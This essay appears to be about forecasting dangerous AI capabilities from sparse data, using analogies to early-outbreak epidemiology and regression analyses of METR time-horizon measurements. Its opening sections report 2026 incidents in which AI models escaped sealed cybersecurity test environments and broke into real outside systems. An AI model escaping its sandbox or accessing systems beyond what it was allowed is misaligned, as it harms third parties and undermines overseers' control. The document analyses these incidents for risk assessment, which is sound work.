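# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from very few early observations

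## What is being estimated, and what AI shares with an outbreak

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating how fast a hazardous ability of AI systems is growing, how often such systems do harm, and when they will reach a level that calls for new safeguards. These abilities include breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons and carrying out AI research without human help. Forecasters often have to work from only three, six or ten observations. Epidemiologists face the same problem in the first weeks of an outbreak, and they have learned a good deal about which early estimates to trust and which errors to expect.

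On 21 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later its competitor Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. That day it found transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 test runs and by the next day had turned up three incidents in which Claude broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. (An incident, here and below, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something dangerous that nobody meant it to do.) Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents,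 but it had stopped the tests before it knew there were three.

Evidence about abilities can be just as thin. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what it could do. METR still had to give a judgement, and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

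### Three quantities

A capability's trajectory is how some measured ability changes over time. The usual summaries are the growth rate r, which is the proportional increase per unit of time, and the doubling time, which is ln 2 divided by r. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Britain in March 2020 grew at a rate of about 0.24 a day, which means they doubled every 2.9 days (0.693/0.24). If an AI ability rises from 1 to 4 on some scale in a year, it has doubled twice, so its doubling time is six months and its growth rate is about 0.12 a month.

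The rate of incidents is the number of incidents divided by exposure, meaning the amount of use, testing or time in which an incident could have happened. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. The rate depends heavily on what counts as exposure. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.8 per 100 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the earlier rate, although the models had behaved no differently. The 141,006 runs are the more useful denominator for estimating how often a cybersecurity test goes wrong in this way.

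Trajectory and rate can change independently. If people use AI systems twice as much and the rate stays the same, the number of incidents doubles without any change in the systems. A capability can also rise steeply while the rate of incidents falls, if safeguards improve faster.

The date on which a capability crosses a threshold (the level at which a system would be dangerous without further safeguards) depends on the capability's trajectory, but estimating that date involves further uncertainties. With a constant growth rate r, the time left is ln(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ r, which equals the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. An ability at one eighth of the threshold is three doublings away, which means 12 months if the doubling time is four months and 24 if it is eight. An error of a factor of two in the present level shifts the date by one doubling time,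 as does a factor-of-two disagreement about the threshold. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, adds that a dated forecast needs a precisely specified target, a variable along which to track progress and a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed.

An interval is a range of values compatible with the data at a stated level, here 95% unless a different one is given. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists one estimate of 12,400 infections in Wuhan by 22 January 2020, with an interval from 3,112 to 58,465, and another of 75,815 by 25 January, with an interval from 37,304 to 130,330. The central estimates differ sixfold, though three days of growth might explain only a doubling. An interval covers only the errors that its model allows for, and these estimates came from models with different assumptions.

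A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before seeing new data. Suppose a forecaster thinks doubling times of four and eight months are equally likely, and a new measurement is three times as probable under the shorter one. The forecaster should now put the probability of four months at 75%. A colleague who started at 10% should move to 25% on the same evidence. Hundreds of measurements would bring their estimates close together, but one or two will not.

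All of this came up in November 2026 over a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, provided the automation of research plausibly explains the gain. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it already had. Cotra works at METR and based the conclusion on a METR investigation in which she took no part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that investigation's central estimate as roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The policy's figure of two lies well inside that range, and its reference period may differ from METR's. According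 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible readings. Informed people therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had already been crossed, which is an easier question than when a threshold still some years away will be crossed.

### Why the observations are few

Developers release only a handful of frontier models, the most capable of their time, each year, and evaluators do not test all of them. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows seven new models between January and early May 2026 and names three recent ones that had not been measured. Each evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for every task, and at least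 one to two weeks, including the time staff spend repairing broken tasks and checking for cheating. Comparisons with humans take even more work. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that trials of whether AI helps people do harm can take months, while models advance from week to week.

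Existing tests also become less useful as models improve. METR regards its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it used. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

The few existing observations are not fully independent. Costa assembled public records on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute (the computing power used to build the model) and a METR time horizon. Of the 71 substantive measurements in this audit, 52 came from METR's programme, so if its tasks favour one kind of model, all 52 share the error.

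Serious incidents are rare and poorly recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms were limited for most risks. New kinds of harm have no history. Before the July review, for example, Anthropic had never tried its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The break-ins happened in roughly that situation. Scarce data also makes changes in trend hard to detect. The research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On one benchmark, it had only about a year of earlier results, too little to detect a break with any confidence.

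Forecasters also lack past forecasts with known outcomes against which to check their methods, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

### The comparison with an outbreak

A case of disease corresponds to an incident, and both need a definition before anyone can count them. Anthropic's original three incidents comprised six test runs, because four runs attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. Health authorities have the same problem when they revise a case definition during an outbreak. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) lists such revisions among the reasons reported numbers differ from true ones.

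Capability growth in AI corresponds to case growth in an epidemic. Early in an uncontrolled outbreak, cases rise by a nearly constant proportion each day, so on a logarithmic scale they form a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Many AI measurements have followed such a line too. Early estimates of the slope can be wrong, as they were for COVID-19 in 2020. The first published studies put the doubling time at about 6 to 7 days, but Pellis and colleagues, using data from many European countries, found an average of just under 3. Overton and colleagues used data on infected travellers to estimate a growth rate of 0.25 a day for Wuhan itself, which also means doubling in under 3 days, so differences between China and Europe don't seem to explain the gap. Over nine days, cases would not quite triple if they doubled every six days, but would rise eightfold if they doubled every three.

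Outbreaks and AI both leave many events unrecorded. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early modelling study, estimated that the authorities in Wuhan detected 5.0% of infections in the first three weeks of January 2020 (interval 3.6% to 7.4%). Growth can still be estimated from so small a share, provided the share stays constant, because multiplying every count by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. A changing share distorts the estimate. If true cases double in a week while the detected share also doubles, recorded cases quadruple and the doubling time looks half as long as it is. *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* cites an analysis of this problem, in which the estimated number of people each patient infected dropped from 5.47 to 3.30 once the analysts assumed a twofold change in reporting over a few days.

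Something similar probably happened with AI in the summer of 2026. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had published, and the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed them. Anthropic's known incidents went from none to three in a day, although the events went back to April. A chart of disclosures by date would show a sudden wave, even though the events were spread over months.

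Delay is another problem that AI shares with an outbreak. People fall ill days after infection and are counted later still, so the latest counts are too low and the least certain, as simulations in *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* illustrate. Cases that take longer to develop are also missing from early data. Overton and colleagues found that the average time from infection to symptoms in one early dataset was 3.49 days as recorded and 4.69 days after correcting for people who had yet to fall ill. Anthropic's record has the same gap. In July, the oldest known incident had gone undiscovered for about three months, but the next round of searching found one that had gone undiscovered for about seven.

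For AI capabilities, the corresponding delay is the time between when a model first exists and when a measurement of it is published. Such delays are best expressed in doubling times. Pellis and colleagues found that about nine days, or three doublings, passed before an intervention showed up in the case counts. If an ability doubles every four months, a two-month delay in testing is half a doubling, so the ability may already be 41% above the published figure.

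### Where the comparison fails

An outbreak grows because infected people infect others, whereas AI models' scores rise because of money, computing power and research. A funding crisis or a new training method can change the trend without any sign of it in earlier data. The closest parallel to contagion is AI that does AI research, which, in Mowshowitz's account of the METR findings, is probably behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This feedback is real, but it depends on experiments, hardware and human decisions, and nobody has measured how much each generation of models contributes to improving the next.

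Most AI incidents do not cause one another. All four of Anthropic's took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left internet access open. They are more like illnesses from a contaminated well than an infection passing from person to person. Removing the shared cause ends the whole series, whereas a growth curve fitted to the four events would forecast a rise for which there is no mechanism. We can also learn less about other test environments from four incidents with one cause than from four unrelated ones.

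Epidemics follow a known family of curves. New infections rise, slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, and then fall, and the size of the population limits how many people can be infected. AI capability has no agreed ceiling, and early data will not reveal one. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data there produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

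AI capability is also harder to quantify than the size of an outbreak. Two hundred cases are twice as many as one hundred, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on the test. Costa compared seven models on the older and newer versions of METR's time-horizon test and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new (interval 1.02 to 1.39). For the same models, a doubling time of six months on the old version becomes about five months on the new one, and neither figure measures how much more dangerous the models became.

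### Which lessons carry over

Epidemiologists' knowledge of counting, selection and delay applies well to AI, because it concerns how people collect records and would hold for almost any events that are discovered late and incompletely. Anthropic's search is a clear example of selection, because a striking event elsewhere determined when Anthropic looked and what it looked for.

Lessons from outbreaks about when to act also apply to AI. Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the detection delay are often more useful for deciding when to intervene than a precise reproduction number, because together they show how long an authority has before cases pass a given level. A developer can make a similar calculation from the doubling time of an ability and the months a safeguard takes to build, so the trigger for starting work may have to be set well below the threshold. Sarma and colleagues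 likewise expect that some consequential decisions will have to be made before the uncertainty resolves.

Models of disease transmission do not carry over to AI capabilities. Their central quantity is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. R₀ is hard to estimate even for a virus. Pellis and colleagues obtained values from 2 to 5 from a single growth rate of 0.25 a day, depending on assumptions about when patients are infectious. Still, R₀ gives disease control a target, since an epidemic shrinks once controls prevent more than 1 − 1/R₀ of transmission. The early Wuhan estimate of 3.11, with an interval from 2.39 to 4.13, put that threshold between 58% and 76%. No similar calculation gives the share of AI research that would have to stop for a capability to level off.

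## Estimating a growth rate from a handful of points

Epidemiologists and AI evaluators both estimate a growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of what they measure. In doing so, they assume that growth is exponential, although other curves may fit the same points.

### Fitting the line

Let x be a model's release date in months and y the logarithm to base 2 of its measured ability, so that one unit of y is one doubling. With n models, the least-squares line has the slope

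b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The slope is in doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b and the growth rate r is b × ln 2. A model's pull on the slope is proportional to the distance between its date and the average date. The first and last models therefore matter most, and a model in the middle hardly matters at all.

The scatter s is the typical vertical distance of the points from the line:

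s = √[Σ(yᵢ − fitted value)² / (n − 2)]

The standard error of the slope follows from it:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The 95% interval for the slope is b ± t × SE(b). The multiplier t is 1.96 when there are very many points, 2.78 when there are six and 12.7 when there are three. It grows so fast because a few points are a poor guide to their own scatter. For a new model released at date x₀, the 95% prediction interval is

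fitted value ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the data.

Suppose six models appear at three-month intervals, with a scatter of half a doubling and an estimated doubling time of four months (b = 0.25). The squared distances from the average date add up to 157.5, so the standard error of the slope is 0.5/√157.5, or 0.040. The interval for the slope runs from 0.139 to 0.361 doublings a month, which puts the doubling time between 2.8 and 7.2 months. This range extends further above the four-month estimate than below it because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope.

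If the line is at 4 hours on the date of the last model, three doublings over the next twelve months will take it to 32 hours. The prediction interval extends 2.6 doublings either side, a factor of about 6, so the forecast ranges from about 5 to 200 hours. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for two thirds of the variance. Even someone who knew the present level exactly could say only that the three doublings would take between 8 and 22 months.

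With three models at the same spacing and scatter, the interval for the trend runs from doubling every 0.6 months to halving every 0.8 months. The interval still includes zero growth with four models and barely excludes it with five.

### More models or a longer span

The number of evenly spaced models and the time they cover vary across the table, while the scatter stays at half a doubling and the estimated doubling time at four months.

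| Models | Span | 95% interval for the doubling time | Uncertainty of a forecast 12 months past the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 2.4 to 12.2 months | factor of 11 each way |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.8 to 7.2 months | factor of 6.2 |
| 12 | 15 months | 3.1 to 5.5 months | factor of 3.4 |
| 6 | 30 months | 3.3 to 5.1 months | factor of 4.3 |
| 12 | 33 months | 3.6 to 4.6 months | factor of 2.7 |

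A longer span improves the estimate of the growth rate more than extra models do. Doubling the span halves the standard error, and an evaluator would need 32 models instead of six to get the same gain within the original 15 months. This is only partly true of forecasts. Twelve models in 15 months give a better twelve-month forecast than six in 30, mainly because twelve points estimate the scatter better, which lowers the multiplier t from 2.78 to 2.23.

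Estimating from a longer span requires assuming that the growth rate was constant throughout. Including older models makes the estimate more precise, but if progress has sped up, the estimate will be an average of the earlier and later rates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

People most often apply this method to METR's time horizons. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Skilled professionals typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

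An AI model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The chance of success is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family. The 80% time horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

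The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on about 86% of 15-minute tasks and about 14% of 16-hour tasks.

METR computes the interval around each horizon by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval very little, because a model tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed a third, always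 failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend separately, after computing the horizons. According to Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR regresses the logarithm of the horizons on release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. Computing the horizons doesn't involve release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the result.

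### From seven months to about four

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. When they left out the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the longer trend to within 11%. They also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models. The worked example also has six models, and its interval of 2.8 to 7.2 months includes both the possible 2024 rate and the seven-month trend.

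By August 2025, a little more data was available. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The 2024 and 2025 figures are each based on few models, so the differences may not reflect steady acceleration.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added more long tasks and switched to new test software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) with the old suite to 131 days (107 to 161) with the new one. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, but METR gave no interval for either figure. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the three oldest models and carried over their old values.

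The line became steeper because the new task suite changed the measured time horizons of the same models. It lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time is just inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and most of the tasks were the same.

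METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for the scatter of the models around the line, which the regression formula measures. The published horizons allow a rough check. The five models from 2025 that METR re-estimated have horizons of 60 minutes (Claude Sonnet 3.7), 121 (o3), 101 (Claude Opus 4), 214 (GPT-5) and 320 (Claude Opus 4.5). A least-squares line through these five, by release date, has a doubling time of 118 days with an interval from 76 to 257. That interval includes the old seven-month trend, so data from the 2025 models alone are not enough to rule it out.

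Adding the two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes each, changes the estimated doubling time to 138 days and narrows the interval to between 111 and 181. The interval narrows even though the scatter rises from 0.3 to 0.6 doublings, because the two older points extend the span of the data from nine months to 32. The seven-month trend now falls outside the interval, so the evidence for faster growth since 2023 is fairly good, provided the GPT-4 measurements are sound. The evidence for a further speed-up within that period is much weaker.

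In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

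### One noisy point at the end of the line

A single model's horizon can be very uncertain when the trend across models is not, and the reverse also happens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true horizon might be less than half the published figure or more than five times as long. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

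The reason is that the model fails too few of the tasks. The January suite has no task longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a random redraw of the suite leaves out several of the hard tasks, the fitted curve does not reach one half until far beyond the longest task, so the interval extends much further up than down.

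Such a point moves the trend more when the other data cover a shorter span. Adding Opus 4.6, at a horizon of 12 hours, to the five models from 2025 shortens the doubling time from 118 days to 107. At 5.3 hours the doubling time would be 146 days, and at 66 hours it would be 68. If the two GPT-4 versions are also included, the same extremes give 141 and 117 days. An estimate of the current pace based only on the last year depends largely on the newest measurement, which is also the least reliable. The older horizons used in these calculations predate a small correction that METR made in March.

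Cotra's own forecast shows how hard this is in practice. In mid-January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, allowed for a possible speed-up, and settled on a median of 24 hours. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, each a factor of about 1.6 from the median. The regression in the worked example would give a factor of 1.9 for the same percentiles, so the forecast was somewhat more confident than six points with that scatter would justify. By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, but no longer found it plausible that AI systems would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

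### How much the analysis matters

The best models of early 2026 were near the limit of what the task suite could measure, so their horizons also depended on modelling choices that had made little difference before. Alexander Barry examined these choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, after METR had found a mistake in its own fit. The software had penalized steep curves, which flattened all of them slightly. That lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth rate. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Over the six or seven doublings since GPT-4, a 20% cut to the latest horizon lengthens the doubling time by only about 5%.

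The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail those, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the failures. When Barry counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa describes a similar effect, in which better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon because two parameters cannot fit both ends of the curve separately. Under the reasonable alternatives that Barry fitted, the 50% horizon of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%.

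A few tasks can change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of curve does. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models score about the same, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, five AI research problems on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. With the lower horizon, the doubling time for the six models of 2025 and early 2026 is 128 days instead of 107.

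Barry is least sure about how long the tasks take humans. He compared several people's attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For experts' estimates, the factor was four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones with overestimated times, so the errors don't simply cancel, and horizons near the top of the suite are probably too long. To estimate by how much, Barry added artificial noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction reduced the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

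Most of these alternatives fall within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical decision.

### Errors that leave the slope alone

Suppose the human times in the suite are all double what they should be, perhaps because METR's contractors know less about each task than people who do such work daily. Every model's horizon would then be doubled too. On the logarithmic scale, all the points would move up by the same amount and the slope would not change. Similarly, missing a constant share of infections doesn't change the estimate of an epidemic's growth rate.

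If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the date when the line crosses a given level shifts, but by less when growth is faster. A tenfold error would move the date by 23 months with a doubling time of seven months, and by 14 months with a doubling time of 131 days.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late-November reanalysis of METR's data. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The reanalysis instead accounted for the uncertainty from having few attempts, from failed attempts and from tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either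 direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the 131-day rate.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows a similar pattern on another benchmark. It used language models to estimate how long people would need for a set of machine-learning tasks, then recalibrated those estimates against the author's judgement on three of the tasks. The recalibration made the horizons three to eight times shorter but lengthened the doubling time only from roughly 5 months to 5.7 (interval 4.4 to 6.8). The doubling time changed because the correction was larger for the longest tasks than for the shorter ones.

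### Errors that bend it

An error distorts the growth rate when it affects old and new models differently. Errors in the human times do this most directly when they vary with task length, because newer models get their horizons from longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. Suppose the recorded times are right at four minutes but half the true value at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. The 7.9 measured doublings between those lengths would really be 8.9, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 116.

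The noise that Barry studied has the opposite effect, since it probably inflates the longest times. If the newest models' horizons should be cut by 30%, and the correction shrinks steadily to nothing for GPT-4, the doubling time since 2023 rises from 131 to about 140 days. A 60% cut, the largest that Barry could not rule out, would raise it to about 158 days, which is still clearly faster than one doubling every seven months. The same errors would distort an estimate based on 2025 alone more, because it would cover only two or three doublings.

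Differences in how evaluators run the tests can also distort the estimated growth rate. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability, including the prompts and tools it receives. When METR ran the same tasks with its old and new test software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this is chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better with the old software. If elicitation improves from year to year, part of the measured growth comes from the evaluators' methods.

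Human time may also be an uneven scale for measuring how difficult tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

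Their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than the logistic method on all 12 measures they used. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original intervals. GPT-4, which anchors the early end of the trend since 2023, is in this range. The two old points that narrowed the interval so much are therefore where the scale is least reliable, which makes the factor-of-two revisions to GPT-4 in Time Horizon 1.1 less surprising.

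Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score without using human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the steady rise comes from the test results as a whole and does not depend on the flat stretch. However, they see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in step with human time beyond 30 hours. If very long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. If they are much harder, the trend in horizons will flatten while the models keep improving.

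## Which curve the points lie on

A regression interval covers the straight lines that fit the data but not the possibility that the points lie on some other curve. Statisticians distinguish parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a formula, from model uncertainty, which concerns the choice of formula. If growth is speeding up or levelling off, a narrow interval for the doubling time is little help because no single doubling time exists.

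### The same six points, different futures

Suppose six models come out three months apart, with time horizons of 17, 26, 85, 66, 110 and 287 minutes. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these horizons implies a doubling every four months and typically misses a point by 0.40 doublings. A faster-than-exponential curve, whose doubling time shrinks from 5.7 months at the first model to 3.1 at the last, fits almost as well. So do two S-curves, one levelling off at 10 hours and the other at 100 hours.

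| Curve | Typical miss, in doublings | At the last model | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.40 | 4.0 hours | 32 hours | 257 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 0.41 | 4.4 hours | 109 hours | 7,300 hours |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 hours | 0.40 | 4.0 hours | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| S-curve, ceiling 10 hours | 0.41 | 3.7 hours | 8.7 hours | 9.9 hours |

The curves differ by less than an hour at the last model, by a factor of 12 a year later and by a factor of more than 700 the year after that. If a forecaster initially thought the exponential and the accelerating curve equally likely, and knew that models scatter by about half a doubling, these six points should move the odds only to 54% to 46%. The data are also compatible with much stronger bends, since the 95% interval for the curvature extends in both directions to more than six times the curvature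 of the accelerating curve in the table.

Waiting six months for one more model doesn't help much, because the accelerating curve and the lower S-curve are each still only about three quarters of a doubling away from the exponential, hardly more than the ordinary scatter. After a year the gap is nearly two doublings, which one good measurement could detect, but by then the forecast year is over.

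The ceiling of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate early. The usual formula is

h(t) = K / [1 + e^(−r(t − m))]

where K is the ceiling, m the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and r the early growth rate. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to

h(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. K and m appear only in the product K e^(−rm), so early data can determine that product but not K and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged, so the two curves look the same at the start.

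When the curve reaches a fraction f of its ceiling, it is −log₂(1 − f) doublings below the exponential. This shortfall is 0.15 doublings at a tenth of the ceiling, 0.4 at a quarter and 1 at a half. If the observations scatter by half a doubling, the shortfall doesn't match the scatter until the curve reaches about 30% of its ceiling. By then the midpoint is only 1.2 doubling times away, or five months if the doubling time is four months.

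### Four curves through METR's data

Moss made this kind of comparison using METR's results up to GPT-5.2. In Moss's statistical model, every AI system has an ability, every task has a difficulty that depends on how long the task takes humans plus a random component, and ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic speeds up steadily, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

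Moss then scored how well each version predicted results left out of the fit. The scores, on a scale of log probability, differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. The forecasts, with their 95% intervals, are much further apart:

| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
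| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss took the 125-year horizon from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that associates it with fully automated coding. For the one-month horizon, the choice among the three curves that reach it moves the central date by 10 months, less than the 14-month width of the exponential's interval. For the 125-year horizon, the choice moves the date by 31 months, more than the 28-month width of the exponential's interval there. The choice of curve therefore matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

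A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period well. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were within about 3 points of one another, but none of them fit a visible kink in 2024 well.

The required success rate can shift the dates as much as the choice of curve. Moss distinguishes 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length from 80% success on a task picked at random. Very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it, so the horizon for random tasks is roughly ten times shorter. On the exponential curve, this delays a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. METR's researchers replied that their 80% figures are already close to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with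 METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the disagreement is unresolved.

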